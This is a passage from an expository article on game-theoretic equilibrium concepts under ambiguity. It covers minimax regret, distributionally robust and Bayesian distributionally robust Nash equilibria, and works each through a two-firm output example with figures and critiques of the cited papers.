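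The compromise also avoids the shutdown in price competition. Suppose customers buy 8 − p units at price p, and each firm's unit cost is between 1 and 4. Under Schlag and Zapechelnyuk's formula, a firm with a cost of 1 charges 2. If its rival slightly undercuts it, the firm misses a profit of about 6. If the rival's cost is 4, the rival charges 4, and the firm earns 6 when it could have earned nearly 12. The two possible losses are equal, so the firm has no reason to raise or lower its price.

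Firms that minimize their maximum regret are also sensitive to extreme outcomes. If the two firms allow for demand of 18, each raises its output from 3 to 4. If demand then turns out to be 6, the price is −2 and each firm loses 8, whereas two worst-case firms would have produced 2 and earned 4 each. Options that a firm does not use can also change its choice. Suppose the rival produces 3 and demand is again 6 or 12. A firm that cannot make more than 3.5 units has less to regret when demand is high, so its best compromise falls from 3 to 2.83, even though it could still produce 3 and earn the same profit as before in either outcome. Many decision theorists consider this dependence on unused options a defect in any rule for rational choice.

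In games with several stages, keeping the priors separate can leave some beliefs undetermined. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk describe a used-car buyer who considers several probabilities that the car is good, including 0 and 1, and who can pay for an inspection. In equilibrium, owners sell only good cars, but the buyer still sometimes inspects. Bayes' rule cannot update the prior with probability 0, because under that prior no car would have been for sale. The theory allows the buyer any of a range of beliefs in its place, and how often the buyer inspects depends on which belief the buyer holds.

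### Bringing probabilities back

Minimax regret gives as much weight to a rare type as to a common one. In *Beyond Bayesian Nash*, Aggarwal and How (2026) try to correct this without relying on a single distribution. In their main example, a Blue team searches for a flag whose location only the Red team knows. Blue has a nominal distribution over the possible locations, but Red may have changed the probabilities.

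Aggarwal and How fix a small probability δ. Any group of types whose total nominal probability is at most δ must keep a total of at most δ, and otherwise the probabilities may change freely. If five types have nominal probabilities of 0.35, 0.35, 0.15, 0.03 and 0.12, and δ is 0.12, the third type's probability may rise all the way to 1, but those of the fourth and fifth cannot exceed 0.12. Let S be the set of distributions that satisfy the condition. In a probabilistically robust minimax-regret equilibrium, Blue minimizes

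max_{μ ∈ S} Σ_t μ(t) · R(t),

where R(t) is its regret if the type is t, and Red plays its best response for each type. Aggarwal and How prove that an equilibrium exists when the sets of strategies are compact and convex and payoffs are continuous, concave in Blue's strategy and convex in Red's.

Firms can apply the same rule to demand. Suppose low demand has a nominal probability of 0.05 and δ is 0.1. Each firm acts as if the probability were 0.1 and produces 3.8. It would produce 3 under plain minimax regret and 3.9 if it trusted the nominal distribution. In this example, maximizing the worst expected payoff over the same set of distributions also gives 3.8.

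In a small game that Aggarwal and How construct, with three types whose nominal probabilities are 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05, plain minimax regret puts a weight of 0.39 on an action that suits only the rarest type. With δ at 0.15, the new rule puts no weight on that action. Its average payoff across the permitted distributions is 0.735, compared with 0.696 for a player who maximizes the worst expected payoff over the same set. But limiting regret again lowers the guaranteed payoff, since the new rule's lowest expected payoff is 0.435, compared with 0.627 for that player.

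This rule requires a nominal distribution and a choice of δ, which plain minimax regret does not, and it is harder to compute. In finite games of this kind, the BNE can be found with a linear program, which computers solve quickly. Finding the new equilibrium means solving a problem in which the unknowns multiply one another. Aggarwal and How solve an easier approximation that does not guarantee an exact equilibrium, then check how close the answer is. In the three-type game, Blue's largest expected regret was 0.6411, and the lowest possible against the same Red strategy was 0.6408.

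They also trained neural networks to search for the flag, in 24 sets of runs against three fixed Red strategies. Blue scored 1 for a capture and −1 for a failure. Networks trained with the new rule had a lower worst-case regret than networks trained on the nominal distribution, by 0.146 to 0.183 on average, while their average scores were not clearly different. Because a capture and a failure are 2 points apart, a difference of 0.18 between the two rules equals about 9 percentage points in the chance of a capture. The new rule's advantage over plain minimax regret was large against one Red strategy, small against another and unclear against the third. It showed no consistent advantage over maximizing the worst expected payoff across the same set of distributions. These runs trained Blue's responses to fixed opponents, so they test the decision rule more directly than the equilibrium.

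## The distributionally robust view that players should prepare for a set of distributions

A firm usually knows something about the odds of high demand, even when it is unsure of them. If demand was high in five of the last ten years, a 40 per cent chance of high demand is believable and a 2 per cent chance is not. Under the distributionally robust view, the firm uses its sales record to rule out some distributions, then prepares for the worst of those that remain. Averaging over the distributions instead would require a weight for each one, and preparing for every outcome would mean ignoring the sales record.

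### Maxmin expected utility

In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler worked out which preferences follow this rule. In their model, an option yields a prize, or a lottery over prizes, in each possible state of the world. A person has a utility function u and a set C of probability distributions over the states, and values an option f at

min_{P ∈ C} E_P[u(f)],

the lowest expected utility that f has under any distribution in C. Economists call the rule maxmin expected utility, because the person picks the option for which this minimum is highest.

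Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that preferences take this form exactly when they satisfy a few axioms. Most are familiar, such as the requirement that a person can rank all options consistently. Two are more distinctive, and Ellsberg's Urn I illustrates both. In the earlier example, a person valued a bet on either colour at $40, but letting a fair coin choose the colour was worth $50. The axiom of uncertainty aversion permits this preference, because it requires that when a person is indifferent between two options, a random mixture of them is at least as good as either.

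The usual independence axiom of expected utility rules out this preference. It requires two equally good bets to remain equally good after each is mixed with the same third option. But if each bet on Urn I is mixed half and half with a bet on black, the red bet becomes the $50 coin toss, while the black bet is still worth $40. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore apply the axiom only when the third option gives the same result in every state, because such an option cannot hedge anything. They call this weaker axiom certainty-independence.

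The theorem also shows that a person's choices determine C uniquely, unless the person is indifferent between all options. It does not explain why the person has that set. A poorly informed person and a well-informed one who strongly dislikes doubt can have the same C. Most work on games builds the set from data and treats it purely as information, although some of the caution it produces may be a matter of taste.

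### The equilibrium

In a distributionally robust Nash equilibrium (DRNE), every player uses this rule. It is a list of actions x_1, …, x_n such that, for every player j,

x_j maximizes min_{Q ∈ A_j} E_Q[u_j(x_j, x_−j, ξ)],

where A_j is player j's own ambiguity set. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Distributionally robust equilibrium for continuous games*, studied this equilibrium for players who choose from a continuous range, as firms do when they set quantities. They trace the model to work by Qu and Goh in 2012 on two-player games with finitely many actions.

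If each A_j contains a single distribution, a DRNE is a stochastic Nash equilibrium. This includes Bayesian players who have averaged their candidates into one predictive distribution. If each A_j contains every distribution over the possible outcomes, a DRNE is a robust-optimization equilibrium, because one of those distributions gives the worst outcome a probability of one and no average can be lower than the worst outcome.

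Liu, Xu and colleagues use an old game-theory example to show how much the rule can matter. A pig and a piglet share a box with a lever at one end and a food dispenser at the other. Whichever animal presses the lever runs to the food and arrives second. The pig loses 6 units by pressing, and the piglet loses 2. The dispenser releases either 4 or 15 units. If the piglet presses, the pig eats everything when there are 4 units and leaves about 4.2 when there are 15, so the piglet's net gain is −2 or 2.2. If the pig presses, its net gain is −6 when there are 4 units and 2.6 when there are 15.

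The chance of 15 units is either 3/4 or 1/4. If both animals know that it is 3/4, there are two equilibria, each with one animal pressing while the other waits. If they know only that it is one of the two values and prepare for the worse one, neither presses and neither eats. A piglet that instead gave the two values equal weight would expect to gain 0.1 by pressing, so it would press while the pig waited, and both would eat. Raising the better distribution's chance of 15 units from 3/4 to certainty would not change what the robust players do, because they consider only the worse distribution.

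*Distributionally Robust Games* (Bauso, Gao and Tembine, 2017) describes the worst case as the move of a virtual player, nature, who picks the distribution. This description can mislead if it suggests a single opponent, because the worst distribution can differ between players. For example, a seller of umbrellas prepares for dry weather while a seller of sunglasses prepares for rain, even if their ambiguity sets are identical. This problem does not arise in the two-firm game, because low demand is the worst case for both firms.

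### Sets that fix a mean or a spread

The simplest kind of ambiguity set contains every distribution with a given mean, and perhaps a given variance or range. Liu, Xu and colleagues point out that these figures are often easier to estimate from past data than a whole distribution. The set places little or no restriction on the distributions' shape.

Knowing the mean can remove the ambiguity. In the two-firm game, only mean demand matters, so firms that know it is 9 produce 3 each. Loizou's *Distributionally Robust Games with Risk-averse Players* proves more generally that, in finite games, if players care only about expected payoffs and know the mean payoff table, their equilibria are those of an ordinary game played with that table.

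When a player's payoff is convex in ξ, meaning that it curves upward, the player gains from variability. Liu, Xu and colleagues show that if the set fixes the mean and perhaps limits the spread, the worst distribution for such a player puts all its probability on the mean. The price floor in the earlier example makes profit convex in demand, because a firm that overproduces loses nothing when demand is low. When the firms knew that demand was equally likely to be 6 or 12, outputs of 4 and 4 were an equilibrium. If they know only that demand lies between 6 and 12 with a mean of 9, the worst case for each is that demand is exactly 9, and outputs of 3 and 3 are an equilibrium. The ambiguity discourages the firms from gambling on high demand, even though they know its average.

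When a payoff is concave in demand, as for a firm whose owners dislike risk, more spread in demand lowers the expected payoff, so the set has to limit the spread. One way is to fix the average distance of demand from its mean. Suppose the mean is 9, the range is 6 to 12, and the average distance is 1.5. The worst distribution then puts a probability of 1/4 on 6, 1/2 on 9 and 1/4 on 12. It uses only the lowest value, the mean and the highest value, so a player can write it down without searching through the set.

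### Balls around a best guess

The other common sets are KL and Wasserstein balls around a nominal distribution, which often consists of the frequencies in past data. In the two-firm game with a nominal distribution of even odds, a KL ball with a radius of about 0.131 lets the chance of ξ = 12 fall to 0.25. Each firm then plans on a mean of 7.5 and produces 2.5. A Wasserstein ball with a radius of 1.5 has the same effect. Larger radii move the firms from the stochastic Nash equilibrium to the robust-optimization equilibrium:

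| Lowest chance of ξ = 12 | KL radius | Wasserstein radius | Planning mean | Output of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 0.020 | 0.6 | 8.4 | 2.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.131 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.368 | 2.4 | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 3 | 6 | 2 |

The table assumes that demand can only be 6 or 12. A KL ball centred on a distribution over these two values imposes this restriction automatically, because no distribution in the ball can give weight to an outcome that has zero probability at the centre. A Wasserstein ball can include other levels of demand, but its radius limits how far the mean can fall, so the planning means up to this point would be the same.

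A Wasserstein ball can allow for a bad year even when the record contains none, but a KL ball cannot. Suppose demand was high in each of the last five years, and the firms use those frequencies as the nominal distribution. A KL ball of any radius then contains only that distribution, so the firms plan on 12 and produce 4 each, as they would if they had no doubt about the distribution. With a Wasserstein radius of 1.5, they plan on 10.5 and produce 3.5 each. If demand had been low in one of the five years, a KL radius of 0.131 would allow the chance of high demand to fall from 0.8 to about 0.57, and each firm would produce about 3.15. With the KL ball, one bad year thus lowers the mean the firms plan on by about 2.55, more than twice as much as it lowers the average of the record.

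Wen, Gao and Chen (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Equilibria over the Wasserstein Distance for Generalized Nash Game*, prefer Wasserstein balls when data are scarce. They argue that sets based on densities, including KL balls, miss events outside the sample, and that a mean and variance estimated from few observations do not describe the distribution well. A Wasserstein ball requires only the sample and a radius, though Wen and colleagues concede that the radius often needs manual tuning.

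A Wasserstein ball also excludes disasters that are both likely and far from the observed outcomes. With five high years and a radius of 1.5, demand can fall from 12 to 0 with probability at most 1/8, because moving that much probability a distance of 12 uses up the whole radius. This limit depends on how the player measures distance between outcomes. The choice of measure is fairly natural for a single quantity such as demand, but a firm unsure of both demand and fuel prices has to decide how large a change in one equals a given change in the other.

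### Why an equilibrium exists

Liu, Xu and colleagues prove that a DRNE exists under conditions that many economic models satisfy. Each player chooses from a bounded, closed and convex set of actions. Each player's payoff is continuous, and it is concave in the player's own action. Expected payoffs are finite, and every ambiguity set is weakly compact, so any sequence of distributions in the set has a subsequence that approaches a distribution in the set. Without this last condition, a set might have no worst distribution, because for each one there could be another that is worse.

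The proof first shows that worst-case expectations are concave. Fix the rivals' actions and write v(x) for a player's worst-case expectation when it chooses x. For any two actions a and b, any λ between 0 and 1, and any distribution Q in the set,

E_Q[u(λa + (1−λ)b)] ≥ λ·E_Q[u(a)] + (1−λ)·E_Q[u(b)] ≥ λ·v(a) + (1−λ)·v(b).

The first inequality holds because the payoff is concave, and the second because v is the minimum over the set. Both hold for every Q, including the one that is worst for the combined action, so v(λa + (1−λ)b) is at least λ·v(a) + (1−λ)·v(b), which shows that a minimum of concave functions is concave.

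Because v is continuous and the set of actions is closed and bounded, the player has at least one best response. If there are two, concavity makes every action between them at least as good, so the best responses form a convex set. Continuity also ensures that if the rivals' actions and the player's best responses to them both converge, the limit of the best responses is a best response to the limit of the rivals' actions. These are the conditions of Kakutani's theorem, so an equilibrium exists. Singh, Jouini and Lisser follow the same steps in *Distributionally robust chance-constrained games* for players who randomize over finitely many actions.

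The argument allows players to have different ambiguity sets, even ones that don't overlap. Gangwani and Sinha (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Games via Coherent Risk Measures*, apply earlier existence results to sets built from finite samples, including divergence and Wasserstein balls. But the argument does require each player's payoff to be concave in their own action. The price floor violates this condition because a firm's profit falls to zero as its output increases and then stays there. Such games may still have equilibria, as in the case of 4 and 4, but this proof does not guarantee them.

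The proof also doesn't establish how many equilibria there are. In an example from Gangwani and Sinha, one player chooses up or down and the other chooses left or right. In state A, both earn 1 if they choose up and left or down and right. In state B, both earn 1 from the other two combinations. The probability of state A is between 0.3 and 0.7. If neither player randomizes, their worst-case expected payoff is 0.3. If either tosses a fair coin to choose, it is 0.5 whatever the other does, and no strategies give more. Any strategy of one player combined with a coin toss by the other is therefore an equilibrium.

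Tossing the coin is worth more than either action it selects, as it was for the trader with umbrellas and sunglasses. Gangwani and Sinha conclude more generally that an analyst cannot tabulate the worst-case expectation for each combination of actions and solve the table as an ordinary game, because the table leaves out the value of hedging. For the same reason, the usual definition of correlated equilibrium for finite games does not apply here.

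### Players who weigh their losses

A player can know the distribution of demand and still act as if it were ambiguous. Suppose a firm knows that demand is equally likely to be 6 or 12 but judges each output by its average profit in the worst two thirds of cases. These include all the low-demand cases and a third of the high-demand ones, so demand is low in three quarters of them. The firm therefore plans for a mean demand of 7.5, as it did with the KL ball.

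The average over the worst share of outcomes is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). Gangwani and Sinha discuss it as one of a family of coherent utility measures, which turn an uncertain payoff into a single value. Such a measure must never penalize hedging, and it must give at least as high a value to a payoff that is at least as good in every outcome. Adding a sure gain to the payoff must raise the value by the same amount, and doubling the payoff must double the value. By a known theorem, every measure of this kind equals a worst-case expectation over some set of distributions around the nominal one, under a mild continuity condition. Another measure in the family is the average payoff minus up to the full average shortfall below it, counting outcomes above the average as zero shortfall. With even odds and the full deduction, the planning mean is again 7.5.

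Gangwani and Sinha prefer to start from such measures because their parameters describe the player's attitude to risk, whereas the radius of a ball reflects both this attitude and statistical doubt. This makes a model easier to interpret but does not help an observer work out why a firm produces 2.5. The sets behind these measures also have the same limitation as KL balls, because none of their distributions gives positive probability to an outcome that the nominal distribution rules out.

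Loizou combines both kinds of caution in *Distributionally Robust Games with Risk-averse Players*, where each player minimizes the highest CVaR of its loss over an ambiguity set. The set fixes the range and mean of the payoffs and limits their average distance from the mean. Each player considers only the worst fraction ε of outcomes, where ε is a risk level between 0 and 1. A player with ε = 1 cares only about the average.

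Loizou illustrates the model with an employee who may shirk and an employer who may inspect. The wage is 15. Working costs the employee between 8 and 12, with a mean of 10, and an inspection costs the employer between 4 and 6, with a mean of 5. If both care only about averages, the employee shirks with probability 1/3 and the employer inspects with probability 2/3. An employer who considers only the worst 1 per cent of outcomes acts as if an inspection cost 6. The employee then has to shirk with probability 0.4 to keep the employer willing to inspect, but the probability of an inspection stays at 2/3, so the employer's greater caution changes only the employee's behaviour.

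These figures follow directly from the payoffs, but Loizou's numerical results differ. They include seven equilibria for this case, and in one of them the employee always shirks and the employer never inspects. That cannot be an equilibrium, because the employer would lose the wage of 15 when an inspection would cost at most 6. The definitions and theorems do not depend on this calculation, but the reported growth in the number of equilibria is poor evidence of the effect of risk aversion.

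### Choices before and after the risk appears

In the basic model, players act once, before they see ξ, but firms can often adjust afterward. In the Japanese summary of *Two-stage distributionally robust noncooperative games*, Hori and Yamashita (2022) let each player make one choice before ξ appears and another after observing it. The first choice maximizes an immediate payoff plus the worst-case expectation of the player's later payoff. The second is a best response to the rivals for each value of ξ. An earlier model in *A class of two-stage distributionally robust games* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2017) had linear payoffs and required the second choice to follow a linear rule. Hori and Yamashita allow nonlinear payoffs and drop that rule. They prove that an equilibrium exists under conditions close to those above, applied to both stages.

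Al-Najjar and Weinstein's objection that worst-case players may abandon their own plans does not apply to this model. By the second stage the player has seen ξ, so no ambiguity remains. Making the best choice for each value of ξ is the best plan under every distribution, so the player has no reason to depart from it.

Hori and Yamashita apply the model to two firms that first produce and then decide how much of their stock to sell. In their numerical tests, the firms produced less and earned less when the ambiguity sets were larger, and they tended to sell all their stock whatever demand turned out to be.

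In the running example, unsold stock shrinks as the firms prepare for a greater chance of low demand. Suppose each unit costs 1 to produce and demand is again 6 or 12. If the firms trust even odds, each produces 3.33, sells all of it when demand is high, and sells only 2 when demand is low, which leaves 1.33 unsold. If the chance of high demand may be as low as 0.25, each produces 2.67 and has only 0.67 unsold when demand is low. If the firms prepare for demand that is certain to be low, each produces 1.67 and sells everything.

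Liu, Xu and colleagues study a game in which one firm moves before the others. A buyer builds its own capacity and also orders from competing suppliers, which must decide how much capacity to build. The researchers find that when the suppliers are less sure of final demand than the buyer is, the suppliers have less reason to invest and the buyer has more. The same shift occurred in the two-firm game, where one firm's caution led the other to expand.

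### Guarantees and shared limits

Some players care less about an average than about a level they can rely on. Singh and colleagues model a player who picks a confidence level α, such as 90 per cent, and wants the highest payoff that it will reach with at least that probability under every distribution in its set. If the set fixes the mean and puts an upper limit on the variance, this guaranteed level is

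mean − √(α/(1−α)) × standard deviation,

where the standard deviation is the largest the set allows. Singh and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists for this set and for one in which the means and variances themselves are uncertain within known limits.

The formula is very cautious. Firms that know only that demand has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of at most 3 plan on demand of 6 at a confidence level of 50 per cent. At 90 per cent, they plan on demand of 0 and stop producing. They plan on 0 because the set includes a distribution in which demand is 0 with probability 0.1 and 10 otherwise. That distribution has the right mean and standard deviation, but a firm that knew demand could not fall below 6 would exclude it.

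Uncertainty can also affect which actions are permitted. *Games with distributionally robust joint chance constraints* (2020) requires each player's action to satisfy that player's constraints with a minimum probability under every distribution in a set. It proves that an equilibrium exists for one set based on densities and four based on means and variances. Wen and colleagues study the harder case in which all players share a constraint, so one player's choice can rule out another's.

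Wen and colleagues use a Wasserstein ball around past observations, which makes their constraint easy to interpret. Suppose there are ten past days and the constraint may fail on at most 20 per cent of days. The players take the two days that came closest to violating the constraint and add up how much worse each would have had to be to violate it. This total must be at least ten times the ball's radius. Otherwise, a distribution within the ball could have a failure rate above 20 per cent.

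Wen and colleagues tested the model on three identical charging stations that set prices for electric vehicles and together had to attract a minimum number of cars. The equilibrium price was about £0.162 per kilowatt-hour with a minimum of 50 or 70 cars, and with a permitted failure rate of 10 or 5 per cent. They found no equilibrium with a minimum of 90 cars or a failure rate of 1 per cent, so in these runs requiring more robustness had no effect until it apparently ruled out an equilibrium. They inferred that none existed because a numerical search failed to find one, which is weaker evidence than a proof. But Kakutani's argument does not guarantee an equilibrium here either, because the actions that satisfy the shared constraint need not form a convex set.

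### What players must know about one another

The models differ in how much players know about their rivals' ambiguity sets. Loizou gives all players the same ambiguity set and makes both the set and everyone's risk level common knowledge. Gangwani and Sinha also use one set that every player knows. Singh and colleagues allow the sets to differ but assume that each player knows the others' sets and confidence levels. In their 2024 paper, Liu, Su and Xu consider different sets the normal case because players learn about the risk from different sources. Their players do not need to know their rivals' decision problems.

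These assumptions conflict less than they appear to, because players who do not know their rivals' decision problems still need some way to anticipate their actions. Suppose firm 1 trusts even odds and firm 2 uses the KL ball with a radius of 0.131. In equilibrium, firm 1 produces 3.5 and firm 2 produces 2. If they meet only once and firm 1 wrongly assumes that firm 2 also trusts even odds, firm 1 produces 3, which is too little. To avoid this mistake, firm 1 would have to know the lowest mean in firm 2's set, 7.5, but not the rest of the set. It would also have to know what firm 2 believes about firm 1, so Harsanyi's regress arises again.

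Firms that meet repeatedly don't need this knowledge. If firm 1 starts with an output of 3, firm 2's best response is 2.25. Firm 1 then moves to 3.375 and firm 2 to 2.06, and with further adjustments their outputs converge to 3.5 and 2. Each firm needs to see only the other's output. The outputs converge in this example because each firm changes its output by only half as much as its rival did. This assumes that the ambiguity sets stay the same while the firms adjust.

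## The combined view that players should average the worst cases

A firm with a short sales record may be unsure where to centre its ball of distributions. Shapiro, Zhou and Lin (2023), in *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, separate two sources of this doubt. A firm that describes demand with a statistical model, such as a normal distribution, may estimate the model's parameters badly. The model may also be wrong whatever parameters the firm uses. They average over the first kind of error and prepare for the worst case of the second. They developed the method for a single decision-maker, and Liu and colleagues extended it to an equilibrium.

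### From a family of models to an average of worst cases

The player starts with a parametric family, a collection of distributions Q_θ that differ only in the parameter θ. In the two-firm game, θ can be the chance of high demand, and the family can consist of the two earlier candidates, 0.3 and 0.7. Bayes' rule gives each candidate a posterior weight, here 1/2. The player then draws a KL ball of radius ε around each candidate, finds the lowest expected payoff in each ball, and averages these worst cases using the posterior weights.

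With a radius of 0.1, the ball around 0.3 contains all probabilities of high demand from 0.113 to 0.515, and the ball around 0.7 contains those from 0.485 to 0.887. A firm that produces anything does worst at the lower end of each ball, where mean demand is 6.68 and 8.91. These average to 7.79, so each firm plans for that mean and produces 2.60.

The balls protect the firms against misspecification. Even odds, for example, are not one of the two candidates, but they lie inside both balls.

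The family also helps when the record contains no bad year. After five years of high demand, firms that used a KL ball around past frequencies planned on 12. A firm that considers 0.3 and 0.7 as the possible chances of high demand puts a weight of 0.986 on 0.7 after the same five years. Averaging the worst cases at a radius of 0.1, it plans on 8.88, and two such firms produce 2.96 each. They still allow for low demand because it has a positive probability under both candidates.

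Several earlier rules are special cases. With a radius of zero, the player averages payoffs over the posterior, and with a single candidate, it prepares for the worst distribution in one KL ball. Shapiro and colleagues point out that if the player used the same ambiguity set for every θ, the average would have no effect. They regard their method as a refinement of using one set throughout, because it gives more weight to the worst cases near plausible candidates. If the radius is 1.21 or more, both balls in the example include the distribution in which low demand is certain, and the firms produce 2 each, as in the robust-optimization equilibrium.

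### The equilibrium and why it exists

Liu and colleagues define a Bayesian distributionally robust Nash equilibrium (BDRNE) as a list of actions x_1, …, x_n such that, for every player j,

x_j maximizes E_θj[ min_{Q: KL(Q‖Q_θj) ≤ ε_j} E_Q[u_j(x_j, x_−j, ξ)] ].

The outer average runs over player j's posterior. Players may have different families, posteriors and radii. Liu and colleagues offer the equilibrium as a way for an analyst to explain or predict market outcomes, such as those under price competition, when firms distrust their own estimates. They don't assume that real firms calculate KL balls.

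Their existence theorem uses much the same conditions as the one for a DRNE, including payoffs that are concave in the player's own action. If there are finitely many candidates, the earlier proof needs only one more step. Each worst-case expectation is concave and continuous, so the average of these expectations is too, and Kakutani's theorem applies.

The theorem matters more when θ can take a continuous range of values, like the mean of a normal distribution. The worst-case expectation must then vary regularly enough with θ for its average to be defined, and Shapiro and colleagues note that this is not automatic. Liu and colleagues assume that the density of ξ varies continuously with θ and prove that a small change in θ moves the ball only slightly. If a distribution in the old ball is just outside the new one, mixing in a little of the new nominal distribution brings it back inside,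 because the KL divergence is convex and the nominal distribution has zero divergence from itself. The smaller the change in θ, the less mixing is needed. The worst-case expectation therefore changes continuously with θ, and its posterior average is well defined.

A BDRNE is also a DRNE with an unusual ambiguity set. Each distribution of ξ in the set is a mixture of one distribution from each ball, weighted by the posterior. Since the choice from one ball does not restrict the choice from another, the lowest expected payoff over all such mixtures equals the average of the separate worst cases. With infinitely many candidates, this requires some technical conditions. In the example, the mixtures give high demand a probability between 0.299 and 0.701, and the firms prepare for 0.299. The combined view is therefore a way to construct the ambiguity set from a model and data, and it does not require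 a new attitude to ambiguity.

### One ball around the averaged odds

A firm could instead average the candidates first, which gives even odds, and then draw one ball around that average. With a radius of 0.1, the chance of high demand can fall to 0.280. The firm then plans on a mean of 7.68 instead of 7.79, and two such firms produce 2.56 each.

The single ball makes firms more cautious because it allows for errors in the weights as well as in the candidates. The smallest departure from the firm's original beliefs that gives a chance of 0.280 raises the weight on the pessimistic candidate from 0.5 to 0.59 and lowers the two candidates' chances from 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.143 and 0.476. In a BDRNE, the weights stay at 0.5.

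Using the single ball is at least as cautious as BDRNE whenever the radius is the same. KL divergence is convex, so if each distribution in a mixture is within 0.1 of its own candidate, the mixture is within 0.1 of the averaged candidates. The single ball therefore contains every mixture that a BDRNE player considers. Here the mixture with a chance of 0.299 has a KL divergence of 0.083 from even odds, which is below 0.1, so the single ball also contains worse distributions.

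The difference grows as the candidate distributions move apart. Suppose demand is certain to be 6 under one candidate and certain to be 12 under the other. A KL ball around a distribution that puts all its probability on one value contains only that distribution, so firms that average the worst cases plan on 9 and produce 3 each, whatever the radius. They have no protection, even though they don't know which level of demand to expect. Firms that use the single ball still plan on 7.68.

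### The approximation for small balls

The worst case in a KL ball looks hard to find because the ball contains infinitely many distributions. A standard duality result reduces the search to a single number, λ:

min_{Q: KL(Q‖Q_θ) ≤ ε} E_Q[u] = max_{λ>0} { −λε − λ · ln E_ξ|θ[exp(−u/λ)] }.

Let μ_θ and σ_θ be the mean and standard deviation of the payoff under candidate θ. When the radius is small, the best λ is large, and the term with the logarithm is close to μ_θ − σ_θ²/(2λ). The best λ is then about σ_θ/√(2ε), which gives a worst case of about

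μ_θ − √(2ε) · σ_θ.

Averaging over the posterior turns the player's objective into the average payoff minus √(2ε) times the average σ_θ. Shapiro and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the posterior mean and the posterior standard deviation. The second term averages the standard deviation under each candidate, whereas the standard deviation of the predictive distribution also reflects the differences between candidates.

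In the two-firm game, the standard deviation of demand is 2.75 under either candidate and 3 under even odds. Multiplying each by √0.2 and subtracting the result from 9 gives planning means of 7.77 for the averaged worst cases and 7.66 for the single ball, both close to the exact figures. The predictive variance of 9 consists of 7.56 from variance within the candidates and 1.44 from the difference between their means, 7.8 and 10.2. A BDRNE firm is cautious only about the variance within the candidates.

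### How far the equilibrium is from a BANE

As the radius shrinks to zero, the players' objectives in a BDRNE become those in a BANE. Liu and colleagues try to bound the distance between the two equilibria. They begin with Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that if the KL divergence between two distributions is at most ε, the probabilities they give to any event differ by at most √(ε/2). It follows that averaging worst cases instead of payoffs lowers a player's objective by at most

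δ = payoff range × √(ε/2),

where the payoff range is the highest possible payoff minus the lowest.

The next step, which converts a difference in payoffs into a difference in actions, fails. Liu and colleagues assume that moving a distance d from the equilibrium lowers the players' combined objective by at least γ·d^ν, with γ positive and ν strictly between 0 and 1. They also assume that payoffs are Lipschitz, meaning that such a move changes them by at most K·d for some constant K. Both assumptions can hold only if γ·d^ν ≤ K·d, which is false when d is small enough. A convex set of actions with more than one point contains points that close to the equilibrium, so the stated bound covers only games where no player has a choice. Their convergence rates for growing samples rely on the same assumption.

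Suppose instead that each player's objective in the BANE is strongly concave with constant m, so moving a distance d from the best response lowers the objective by at least (m/2)·d². With the rivals' actions fixed, let d be the distance between a player's best responses under the BANE and BDRNE objectives. These objectives differ by at most δ at any action, so the BANE objective at the BDRNE best response is at most 2δ below its maximum. Hence (m/2)·d² ≤ 2δ, which gives d ≤ 2√(δ/m).

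Suppose also that when the rivals' actions change, the best responses in the BANE change by at most L times as much, with L below 1. Let D be the distance between the two equilibria, measured by the largest difference in any player's action. A player's action differs partly because its objective differs, which accounts for at most 2√(δ/m), and partly because its rivals act differently, which accounts for at most L·D. So D ≤ 2√(δ/m) + L·D, which means that

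D ≤ 2√(δ/m) / (1 − L).

This bound proves that the equilibria converge as the radius shrinks, but it can be very loose. In the two-firm game, m is 2 and L is 1/2. If each output must lie between 0 and 4, profits range from −8 to 32, and a radius of 0.1 gives a bound of about 8.5. The outputs actually differ by 0.40 and could not differ by more than 4.

A firm's output depends on the profit from producing slightly more, so a bound on that marginal profit is more informative. If each action is a single number, payoffs are differentiable, and ξ can change the marginal payoff by at most r, a similar argument gives D ≤ r·√(ε/2) / (m(1 − L)). In the example, r is 6 and the bound is 1.34. This bound also shrinks with the square root of the radius, whereas the first shrinks with the fourth root.

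### Choosing the radius

Shapiro and colleagues warn that making each ball just large enough to contain the true distribution may be too conservative. If the true odds are even, this requires a radius of 0.087 in the two-firm game. The ball around 0.3 then also contains chances as low as 0.124, and the firms plan on a mean of 7.87 when the true mean is 9. This radius is also hard to choose, because a firm has to estimate the true distribution from its data.

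They propose a smaller ball that only has to contain some distribution with the same best decision as the true distribution. The firm approximates that decision with the one that would have been best on past data. The radius then varies with θ, and a candidate that fits the data poorly may need a larger ball.

Shapiro and colleagues tested these choices on a seller who orders stock before learning demand and loses more from running short than from ordering too much. In one test the seller had five past observations and modeled demand as exponential, although it came from a truncated normal distribution. Averaging over the posterior without any balls gave an average cost of 35.8 and a variance of 1,119. The smaller balls, with an average radius of 0.07, raised the cost slightly to 36.2 and cut the variance to 824. Balls meant to contain the true distribution, with an average radius of 0.58,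 raised the cost to 43.1 and cut the variance only a little further, to 802.

When the model was correct, the smaller balls again reduced the variance by more than a quarter with five observations, while the average cost rose by less than 1 per cent. None of these calibrated radii lowered the average cost, so the balls are useful to a seller who wants steadier results but not to one who cares only about the average. Caution led this seller to order more, because shortages cost more than surplus stock, whereas it leads the two firms to produce less.

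In the same tests, the method gave a better combination of average cost and variance than a type of Wasserstein ball around the data when the model was right, but a worse one when the model was wrong. It did better than KL balls around the data in almost every test, according to Shapiro and colleagues because it includes demand levels missing from the sample.

### Bayesian ambiguity sets

A decision-maker who averages worst cases can still examine a single distribution. Each ball has its own worst distribution, but mixing them with the posterior weights produces one distribution with exactly the same expected payoff. In the two-firm game, this mixture gives high demand a probability of 0.299. Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025) therefore overstate their objection, in *Decision Making under the Exponential Family*, that averaging leaves no single worst distribution to examine.

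Their other objection concerns computation. Averaging worst cases generally requires two rounds of sampling, first to draw candidates and then to draw outcomes from each. They propose two alternatives, which they call Bayesian ambiguity sets, that require at most one. The first is the single ball around the predictive distribution. The second contains every distribution Q for which

E_θ[KL(Q‖Q_θ)] ≤ ε,

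so it limits the average divergence of Q from the candidates.

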